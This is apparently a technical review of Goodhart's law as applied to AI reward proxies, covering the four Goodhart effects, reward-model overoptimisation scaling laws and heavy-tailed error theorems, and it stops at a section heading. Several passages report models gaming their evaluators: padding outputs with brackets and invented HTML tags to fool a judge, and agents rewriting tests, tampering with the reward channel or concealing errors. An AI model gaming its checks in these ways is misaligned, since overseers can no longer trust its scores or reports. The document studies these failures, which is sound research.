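# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects as predictors of proxy failure

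## The four Goodhart effects and what it would mean for them to predict failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people start using it to guide their decisions. Most people know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording came later than the original point, which the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975.

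AI developers constantly run into Goodhart's law because they can rarely compute whether an answer is helpful or whether a program does what its user needed. Instead, they train and select their systems on scores that approximate these qualities. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Recent work on AI agents, such as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), still uses these names. A harder question is whether anyone can use them to predict which score will fail, and how.

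### Proxies and optimisation pressure

The goal, or true reward, is what the designers want from an output. The proxy is the score they optimise in its place, the evaluator is whatever produces that score, and the error is the proxy score minus the true reward for a given output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the main evaluators now in use. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give the preferred answer the higher score. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers in place of people. A verifier is a program, such as a test suite or a checker of final answers in mathematics. All of them discard information. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

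The goal can't be measured directly, so experimenters studying the error need a stand-in for the goal, called the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the large model's scores.

There are two common ways to optimise. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy (the model before anyone has optimised it against the proxy), scores them all and keeps the top scorer. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, step by step, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers usually measure how hard either method has pushed by the KL divergence, which compares the output distribution of the optimised model, π, with that of the base policy, π₀:

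KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates the scale with a simple case. If someone samples from the base policy until an output lands in a chosen set, which a single draw hits with probability p, the KL divergence of the result is −log p. Ten nats therefore correspond to selecting a region that the base policy reaches about once in 22,000 tries.

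For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

We can derive the formula by replacing each output with its percentile u on the proxy, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base policy. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n−1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which makes the divergence log n − (n−1)/n. This is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Because the growth is logarithmic, best-of-n is a gentle optimiser, and going from 5.9 to 10 nats takes sixty times as many draws. Reinforcement learning reaches such divergences with less compute. In the settings that OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarisation, it typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

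*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when repeated draws are unlikely to coincide, roughly when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. This is usually true of long written answers but not of yes-or-no ones. KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure between methods, though it is a fair one within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score.

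### The four effects, with one example

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands the original post into a paper, defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. Garrabrant's running example is basketball, where the goal is playing ability and the proxy is height.

Height does help in basketball. Even so, Garrabrant observed, the best player of the day stood only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. That is the **regressional** effect. The simple model is

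proxy = goal + noise

where the noise covers everything that moves the proxy without moving the goal. Anyone who selects for a high proxy selects partly for the goal and partly for the noise, so the winner's true value predictably falls short of its score. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores four points above average will be, on average, two points above average in truth. The result disappoints, but a higher score still means a better candidate. Regression to the mean and the winner's curse are older names for the same thing. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable, since it appears whenever the measure is inexact.

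The **extremal** effect arises because cases in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ altogether from the ordinary cases in which people observed the proxy and goal going together. For example, a basketball scout who ranked everyone by height would first sign Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″. Wadlow's height was due to a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

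Manheim and Garrabrant separate two routes to it. In *model insufficiency* the proxy is a simplified account of the goal that happens to be nearly right in the region where someone fitted it. Formally the proxy equals the goal plus an extra term, small for ordinary cases and large for extreme ones. A scout who fits a straight line to players between 5′8″ and 6′8″ could miss a bend further up, just as a low-degree polynomial misses higher-order terms that hardly matter in the observed range. In a *change of regime* the relationship itself is different past some point a:

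goal = proxy + x, where proxy ≤ a
goal = proxy + y, where proxy > a

Even a perfect fit to the observed range does not protect against failure here. Wadlow is an example, because his height had a different cause from that of most tall people.

Garrabrant adds an abstract example of how extremal failure can turn gains into losses. A goal and a proxy have a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, except that every point further than some large distance from the centre is removed. We draw k points and keep the one with the highest proxy value. As k grows, the chosen point at first improves on both measures. With enough draws, though, it approaches the boundary point with the highest proxy value, where the goal is only average, because the outcome now depends on the shape of the boundary rather than on the correlation.

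Reversing the basketball example illustrates the **causal** effect. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and starts practicing. Their skill, now the proxy, improves, but their height doesn't change. In the simple model, the goal causes the proxy or a third factor causes both, so raising the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant list three ways to intervene. The first is acting on the shared cause, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and scores on two tests stop tracking each other. The second is fixing a variable on the causal chain between goal and measure, and the third is setting the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. Even someone who understood the relationship perfectly could destroy it by intervening. If someone misjudges the causal structure but only selects among existing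 cases, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the failure as regressional or extremal. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure.

Aspiring professionals might also lie about their height, which is an example of the **adversarial** effect. This effect requires a second agent whose own goal competes with the first goal for resources. Because the agent knows which proxy is in use, it has a reason to make high proxy values coincide with what it wants. It can do this through any of the other three effects. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects", in which the incentive itself creates the gaming. Researchers disagree over whether a model in training counts as such an agent.

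### Telling the effects apart, and what to do about each

The original post gives two rules for diagnosing failures. Causal failure disappears if one samples cases that already have a high proxy value instead of acting to raise the proxy. Extremal failure does not occur when the goal and proxy are correlated and jointly normal, but regressional failure still does.

The sampling rule works rather well for language models. Best-of-n doesn't change the base policy and only chooses among its outputs, so by Garrabrant's criterion it cannot produce causal failure. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation, a fall in the gold reward as the proxy kept rising, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. On a strict reading, the decline under best-of-n therefore has some other source. Applying the rule takes a lot of compute when optimisation pressure is high, because matching a trained policy by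 sampling may take tens of thousands of draws or more.

The rule about normal distributions comes from a mathematical example, so applying it to data takes more care. In a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, the average goal rises linearly with the proxy, without limit. A gold reward that starts to fall as the proxy rises therefore rules out that distribution. It doesn't show that the failure is extremal, because noise with some other distribution might also cause it. There is no comparable rule for adversarial failure.

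Garrabrant ranks regressional failure as "by far the most benign" of the four and the hardest to avoid. When it is the only effect present, one should still choose the option with the highest proxy value, and look for proxies that correlate more closely with the goal. One can estimate the option's true value by discounting its score by the expected error, or by checking it with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine-learning practitioners use the second method when they hold back part of their data for testing.

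The remedy for causal failure is to choose between existing cases where possible, and otherwise to establish that the proxy causes the goal before intervening. For extremal failure, Garrabrant recommends regularisation, which penalises departures from familiar cases, and quantilisation, which picks at random from some top fraction of the options instead of taking the very best. Both aim for a high score rather than the highest possible one, to stay within the domain where the proxy was useful.

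He has little to offer against adversarial failure. Keeping the proxy secret may work against adversaries who are not superintelligent. His other idea is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything of their own to the option that wins. He does not think this is a good plan ("it is just all I have").

The remedies conflict. Choosing the top-scoring option is best when the only error is regressional, but it is a mistake when there is extremal error. The last resort against adversaries is to optimize the proxy even harder, and Garrabrant concedes that extremal failure would then ruin the result anyway. A developer who misdiagnoses the failure may well apply a remedy that makes it worse, so it matters in practice whether the taxonomy can be used to diagnose failures.

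### Naming, diagnosing and forecasting

People might want a scheme like this to name a failure that has already happened, to identify the mechanism behind it from data, or to forecast, before any optimisation begins, which proxy will break and how.

Naming is the easiest, and even here the scheme is loose. Gregor (2006), in *The Nature of Theory in IS*, a paper on theory in information systems research, says that a good classification has exhaustive, mutually exclusive classes and simple rules for assigning cases to them. Garrabrant's "at least" leaves open whether the list is exhaustive, and Manheim and Garrabrant state that the effects "often occur together". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful.

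The same failure can fit more than one of the four effects. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, with a small language model as judge in place of the usual answer check. The model was soon producing masses of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge accepted. A reader could call this extremal, since no ordinary answer looks like that, or adversarial, since the output fools the judge. Choosing between the labels would not settle what to do next.

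Diagnosing the mechanism behind a failure requires evidence that would differ from one mechanism to another. The sampling rule is such evidence, but a label chosen because the failure resembles an example is not.

Success at explanation does not guarantee success at forecasting. Gregor notes that people can predict rain from the look of the clouds without knowing how precipitation works, and that a case study can explain why users came to dislike a computer system without letting anyone predict how much the next group will dislike theirs. The statistician Galit Shmueli makes a similar point about models in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). Researchers use explanatory modelling to test hypotheses they already have and predictive modelling to forecast new observations, and a "wrong" model sometimes predicts better than the correct one. So the four effects could be a true account of why proxies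 fail and still not help predict which one will fail next. A forecast could also succeed without them, as when Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, identified before training which flaw in the judge a model would exploit first.

Using the four effects to predict failure would require committing beforehand to a claim that could turn out false. That claim would have to rest on measurements, such as how the errors are distributed, which outputs the evaluator's training data covered, and whether anyone stands to gain by gaming the score. This is easy enough for a basketball club that selects players by height. If the club takes applicants' word for their height, it should expect lies long before it meets someone like Robert Wadlow, who would have been too tall to play well. If it measures everyone itself and draws on ordinary applicants, it should expect little worse than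 some tall, mediocre players. Failures of reward proxies are harder to predict because the proxies' errors are mostly unknown until optimisation exposes them.

### What there is to explain

The best-documented fact about reward proxies is that optimising them helps at first and hurts later. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rises and then declines while the proxy score keeps rising. In the experiment with the brackets, the judge's score rose sharply while the model's real accuracy on test problems peaked early. Regressional error in its simple normal form cannot produce such a curve, so either the curve must have another cause or the noise must be of a different kind.

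Proxies also fail at the extremes of their range after tracking the goal well in the middle. Wang and colleagues say that strong optimisation drives a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score comes to depend mostly on superficial features that previously correlated with quality. A reward model may therefore rank ordinary answers much as people would but be nearly useless on the answers it scores highest, which are the ones that optimisation produces.

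Some models also appear to exploit their evaluators deliberately. Wang and colleagues catalogue selective compliance and concealed errors under AI judges and, among agents that use tools, rewriting tests and tampering with the reward channel. An agent that edits its own test suite has changed the evaluator, rather than finding a strange answer that happens to score well. The evaluator's accuracy on honest work does not affect how easily the agent can do this.

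## The case for reading the four effects off the reward curve

On the most ambitious view of the taxonomy, each effect shapes a different part of the curve that the true reward follows as it rises and then falls. If that is right, a developer could fit a formula to the early part of the curve, estimate how much each effect reduces the true reward, and forecast how far they can optimize the proxy before the true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues proposed this reading in 2022, using GPT-3 models that are now many generations out of date. Later researchers still try to reproduce, explain or correct the 2022 formulas.

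### The experiment

Gao and colleagues borrowed their set-up from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the same project as the gold reward, because collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much. This model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score counted as better. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main runs, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

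All the scores were shifted so that the base policy's average was zero, and the gold scores were scaled to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

### Two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues expressed the gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like a distance. If R(d) is the gain in gold reward over the base policy, two short formulas fit the data:

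best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ for each method and each reward model. Roughly, α drives the early gain and β the later decline. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying candidates on their data rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but when they tried this, the formula extrapolated much worse.

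Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. Under best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Under reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
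| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score under best-of-n. That is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws, with a gain of 0.8. The gain falls to 0.76 by 1,000 draws and 0.53 by 60,000, and it reaches zero at 16 nats, which would take more than 20 million draws. Halving β would move the peak to 16 nats and double its height.

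Forecasts of the peak are more sensitive to errors in α/β under reinforcement learning, because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on that ratio. If the true ratio is 3 and the estimate is 3.3, the predicted KL will be more than 80% too high. Under best-of-n, the same 10% error would make it 21% too high.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their later results up to n = 60,000 well. They tested the reinforcement learning law less strictly, by fitting it to the low-KL part of their data and checking it against the rest. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which grow roughly linearly with d, but not closely enough for a linear fit to extrapolate well.

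A rise followed by a fall is one of four shapes the true reward curve can take under conditions that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derived in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

Theory has since caught up with part of the best-of-n law. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took a fixed set of answers and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores, in proportion to the exponential of the score. They showed that near the starting point the goal improves by approximately

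A · √KL + B · KL

which is the best-of-n law with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The first coefficient has a simple meaning:

A = √2 × (covariance of goal and proxy) / (standard deviation of proxy)

The second depends on third-order moments, which measure how lopsided the joint distribution of goal and proxy is. If the two are jointly normal, these moments are all zero, and so is β. A nonzero β near the base policy therefore shows that goal and proxy are not jointly normal. Garrabrant said that extremal failure doesn't occur under joint normality, so this result is probably the best theoretical support for linking β to the extremal effect.

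However, it only covers gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues tested their forecasts on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, at divergences of up to 0.1 nats, and found that including B made the forecasts more accurate. They caution that a negative B means the gains are starting to level off and does not predict an eventual decline.

### Which coefficient belongs to which effect

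Gao and colleagues began with the regressional effect, because it is the only one of the four for which they could prove what the curve should look like. Suppose the true reward X is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and the proxy adds independent normal noise Z with mean zero and variance τ². Among answers with proxy score c, the density of X is proportional to

exp( −x²/2σ² − (c − x)²/2τ² )

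The exponent is quadratic in x, so X is still normally distributed, and its mean is the value of x that makes the exponent largest. That happens where x/σ² = (c − x)/τ², which gives

average true reward at proxy score c = c · σ²/(σ² + τ²)

The fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) is always positive, and drawing more samples can only raise the winning score, so under these assumptions best-of-n cannot lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues proved that the formula also holds approximately for noise of any shape, as long as it stays within a narrow range.

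Because their gold rewards did fall, they looked for an explanation beyond this simple noise. They attributed the decline mainly to another effect rather than to a different kind of noise, such as heavy-tailed noise, and assigned the effects as follows.

**Regressional loss shows up in α, the initial slope of the gold reward.** The proxy score and the gold reward both rise roughly in proportion to d at first, but the gold reward rises less steeply. Gao and colleagues read the difference between the two slopes as regressional loss, so for a given proxy slope, a larger α means less loss. The formula from Choi and colleagues confirms this reading in the simple normal case. The gold reward's slope is √2·σ²/√(σ² + τ²) and the proxy's is √2·√(σ² + τ²), so the ratio of the first to the second is σ²/(σ² + τ²). If goal and noise both have a variance of one, the proxy gains 2 points per unit of d and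 the true reward gains 1.

**Extremal loss accounts for most of β.** Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from extremal effects, in which they include a reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers, such as rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. They argue this partly by elimination. This explanation also fits their finding that β shrinks steadily as reward models get larger, which they interpret as larger models being more robust on unfamiliar answers.

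**Causal loss looks like regressional loss.** A reward model may reward a feature that accompanies quality only because the two share a cause. Selecting for that feature wastes effort just as selecting for noise does, so Gao and colleagues would not expect the curve to distinguish the two effects. They use "causal" more loosely than Garrabrant, whose sampling rule implies that causal loss could appear only under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with sampling at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning lagged at first but reached a higher peak in gold reward, so the comparison shows no sign of a large additional loss.

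**Adversarial loss is absent from the reward curve.** Gao and colleagues use this label only for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they thought their models were too weak to do this. They warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

Even in the original paper's interpretation, the curve separates at most two effects, because it has only two coefficients. One covers both regressional and causal loss, and neither covers adversarial loss.

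### What the coefficients predict

If α and β follow a regular pattern, a developer can use them to forecast results for a reward model that nobody has optimised against yet. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across sizes and vary only β, which let them predict the peak gold reward for reward models of different sizes.

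The effect of training data was harder to describe. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β followed no clean trend. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since filled much of this gap in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They reran the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 draws, and found that the peak gold reward grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

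Aouad and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the possible gain is at most about

σ · √( 2 · min(KL, log M) )

The KL term explains why gains are proportional to d at first. The log M term caps the gains at a level set by how much information the comparisons give about which answers are good. Gains stop growing in this model even though no answer is unusual or out of distribution, so a curve that flattens is weak evidence of extremal failure. A curve that falls is stronger evidence, because someone who made the best use of the comparisons would never do worse with a higher KL limit.

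The result about policy size bears most directly on adversarial failure. If gold reward declined because policies found flaws in the proxy, we would expect larger policies to find them sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. Repeating the comparison with a much larger reward model gave similar results. This suggests that the peak's position depends on the proxy and not on how capable the policy is, which would make the peak much easier to forecast.

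It rests on only two policy sizes, though, and newer evidence suggests the opposite for some evaluators. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with language models as judges and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, larger policies reached their best gold ratings earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one near step 320, while the two smallest were still close to their best when the run ended at about step 460. When the judges answered without reasoning, larger policies got better gold ratings.

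Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured KL, so both results could be true if KL grows faster per step in larger policies. In the 2022 experiment, however, it grew more slowly in the larger policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they note that they cannot identify the mechanism from their data.

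Their results also count against a suggestion in Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever mix of model size and data had produced them. The paper reported weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could predict robustness from an ordinary accuracy test. But in the story-writing experiment, the judges that didn't reason produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though the judges that reasoned were more accurate on held-out comparisons at every size. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge did not reason either, which may have biased the comparison.

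Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL, which developers often add to the reward during reinforcement learning to keep the policy near its starting point. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL, but its gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. A KL penalty is a form of regularisation, which Garrabrant recommended as a defence against extremal failure, but here it helped only by making training settle at a lower KL, which stopping early would achieve just as well. This finding may not be general, because Gao and colleagues said in a discussion of the paper that they had seen the same behaviour in other environments but not with some other training settings.

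The last prediction concerns retraining. Developers often collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. Suppose that they do this k times, that each round covers a distance of d/k, that these distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds gain

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The additional gain over a single round covering the same distance is β · d · log k. Gao and colleagues inferred that retraining reduces the losses in β, which they regard as mostly extremal, but doesn't change the regressional losses in α. This is plausible because a new reward model has been trained on the unfamiliar answers but still scores them noisily. The formula can't hold for large k, because it implies that k rounds can reach a peak k times as high as one round can, so reward could grow without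 limit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a reward model over four rounds. Overoptimisation shrank, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

### Where this reading is weak

Gao and colleagues argued for their assignment of effects to coefficients but did not test it. The successful forecast at n = 60,000 supports the formula d(α − βd), but the formula would be just as accurate if β were unrelated to extremal failure. A test would have to vary one effect while holding the others fixed, then check that only the expected coefficient changed. For example, it could train reward models on a narrower range of answers without making them noisier.

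There are reasons to doubt that the coefficients would pass. By Choi and colleagues' formula for B, independent noise can bend the curve downwards if its distribution is skewed towards high values. Such noise isn't extremal in Garrabrant's sense, but it would affect β. Adding normal noise to the proxy would also change β as well as α, unless β was zero to begin with, because both formulas divide by some power of the proxy's standard deviation.

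The reinforcement learning law has a further problem, which is that its α depends on the unit of measurement. If someone measures distance in a different unit, so that d = c·d′, the law becomes

R = c·d′ (α − β log c − β log d′)

and part of the old β has moved into the new α. Switching from nats to bits would do this, and it obviously can't change how much reward the policy is losing to noise. The formula for retraining has the same ambiguity, since one could just as well describe the term β log k as an increase in α. The best-of-n law doesn't have this problem, because a change of unit rescales its two coefficients without mixing them. Anyone who wants to read effects off the curve should therefore use best-of-n, where α is at least a real initial slope.

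Gao and colleagues tentatively described the links between coefficients and effects as "initial correspondences". When a reader objected that there was no reason for the effects to separate so neatly, they replied that regressional loss from simple noise can be cleanly separated, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

The experiment also used only one family of models and one set of prompts, although Gao and colleagues mention seeing similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a system that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Most importantly, the gold reward came from another reward model with the same architecture as the proxy. The two may have shared blind spots, in which case the experiment would understate the true loss. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between the raters' labels and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues thought might well be most of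 the difficulty.

In one of their examples, they asked the policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a proxy with 12 million parameters to rank the answers. The highest-ranked of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The highest-ranked of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes and the damage they do to passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

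## The case that the tails of the error decide the outcome

Gao and colleagues ruled out simple noise as the cause of the falling gold reward, but their proof covered only normal noise and noise that stays within a narrow range. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, found that when independent noise takes extreme values more often, the true reward can rise under light selection and then fall back to where it started. By Garrabrant's definitions this is a regressional failure, which he ranked as the most benign of the four. If Thomas and Kwa are right, a developer can predict the effect of optimisation better from the distribution of the error than from the name of the Goodhart effect.

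### Why the shape of the noise matters

Suppose the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is the error, and we keep only outputs that score at least t. An output can reach t by having a high true reward, a large error, or some of each. Among the outputs we keep, the most common of these combinations will be the one that was most common before selection.

If X and Z are independent standard normal variables, the density of a pair (x, z) is proportional to exp(−(x² + z²)/2), so (x² + z²)/2 is how far the log density falls below its maximum, in nats. For a total of 6, the drop is 18 nats if it all comes from the error but only 9 if each variable contributes 3, so the density is about 8,000 times as high at the balanced pair. On a plot with error on one axis and true reward on the other, the contours of equal density are circles centred on the origin, and the line x + z = 6 touches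 the smallest circle it reaches at (3, 3).

Thomas and Kwa contrast this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), where the joint negative log density is √x + √z, up to a constant. For a total of 100, this sum is 10 nats if one variable supplies all of it and 14.1 if each supplies 50, so the lopsided pair is about 60 times as probable. The contours of equal density bend towards the origin, so the most probable points on the line x + z = 100 are at its ends. For tails proportional to exp(−xᶜ), the contours switch from convex to concave as c falls below 1, and at c = 1 every split is equally probable.

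When the true reward and the error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, a very high score is equally likely to come from either. About half the outputs we keep are excellent and the other half score well because of error, so the average true reward still climbs as the threshold rises. A difference in scale can upset this balance. Suppose the two distributions have the same shape but the true reward has half the scale. The error is then about 46 times as likely as the true reward to exceed 100, and about 350,000 times as likely to exceed 1,000. Raising the threshold tenfold makes the excellent outputs ten times as valuable but more than 7,000 times rarer relative to the others, so their contribution to the average shrinks toward zero.

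Light selection still helps, because a fairly good output with a modest error can clear a low threshold. Thomas and Kwa plotted an example in which the error's density falls as exp(−2√|z|) and the true reward's roughly as exp(−x^0.8). As they raised the threshold from −5 to 150, the expected true reward first rose and then fell. Noise alone produced this curve, which has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues found.

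### Two theorems about thresholds

A technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), gives precise conditions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) repeats these results and adds new ones about reinforcement learning. Both theorems about thresholds assume that error and true reward are independent and that true reward has a finite mean.

The first theorem covers *subexponential* error, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed. If error is subexponential, the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one huge draw is nearly always responsible. The true reward's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1,

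tᵖ · P(X > t) / P(Z > t) → 0

Under these conditions, the average true reward of outputs that score at least t returns to the average for all outputs as t grows. Thomas and Kwa named this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another.

The second theorem requires P(Z > t + 1) / P(Z > t) to approach zero as t grows, as it does for normal or bounded error. If this holds and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward among outputs above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

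The difference between the two cases comes from how much a higher true reward improves an output's chance of passing. An output with true reward x passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − x. Suppose errors exceed z with probability 1/z³. With a threshold of 100, an output with a true reward of 2 is 6% more likely to pass than one with a true reward of 0. With a threshold of 1,000, it is only 0.6% more likely to pass, so raising the threshold makes it discriminate less. With standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the output with a true reward of 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as the other.

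Exponential error is the borderline case, because the better output's advantage doesn't depend on the threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out this case for a true reward uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected true reward rises with the threshold until it reaches a plateau, then stays constant. So independent noise can make the expected true reward keep rising, level off or fall as the threshold increases.

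The outcome also depends on the tail of the true reward. If it is sufficiently heavier than the error's tail, X and Z swap roles in the first theorem, and strong selection increases the true reward without increasing the average error.

The theorems describe behavior in the limit, but a simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows that true reward can start to decline early. They drew true reward and error independently, usually giving the true reward twice the spread of the error, and selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. With normal error, the true reward rose throughout. They also tested six combinations with heavy-tailed error, either log-normal or Student's t. In five, the true reward began to decline after between a hundred and a thousand samples, and in the sixth it peaked near the maximum number of samples. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is heavy enough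 to make its variance infinite, selection never increased the true reward.

### How selective one can afford to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang asked how far selection can go before it stops helping, looking at the correlation between goal and proxy among the top-scoring fraction α of candidates. In their *weak* Goodhart's law this correlation falls to about zero, so further optimisation is useless, while in the *strong* version it becomes negative, so further optimisation does harm.

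Independent noise can make the correlation negative because power-law errors overshoot a higher threshold by more. If the error's density falls as z⁻ᵇ, errors that exceed some level z exceed it by z/(b − 2) on average. Suppose b = 3.5 and outputs pass if they score at least 10. Outputs with a true reward of 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that do have an average score of 16.7. Outputs with a true reward of 1 need an error of only 9, and those that pass average 16, so among the outputs that pass, the worse ones score higher on average.

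For a bounded goal and power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that trouble starts when α is roughly equal to the noise-to-signal ratio, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. With independent error, this ratio follows from the overall correlation ρ between goal and proxy:

ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

By this rule, with a correlation of 0.9, one should keep about the top 49% of candidates and no fewer. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Safely picking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

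These figures are alarming mainly because of the assumed tails. When the goal and error are both normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation among top scorers persists until α is about exp(−1/2ε²). At ρ = 0.99 this is one candidate in 50 billion, instead of one in seven. The goal keeps improving even past that point. A heavy tail in the goal can also delay the strong effect. In an example with ε = 1/256 and power laws for both, it appeared only when selecting about one candidate in 4 million, even though the error had the heavier tail. Developers often judge a reward model by a correlation measured on ordinary outputs, but this is a poor guide to how hard they can optimise it.

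El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated numerically the case of a bounded goal and log-normal error, and found a stranger curve in which the goal rises, falls and then recovers, though they had doubts about the numerical accuracy. Log-normal error meets the conditions of the first theorem above, so any recovery must eventually reverse.

### Training with a KL penalty

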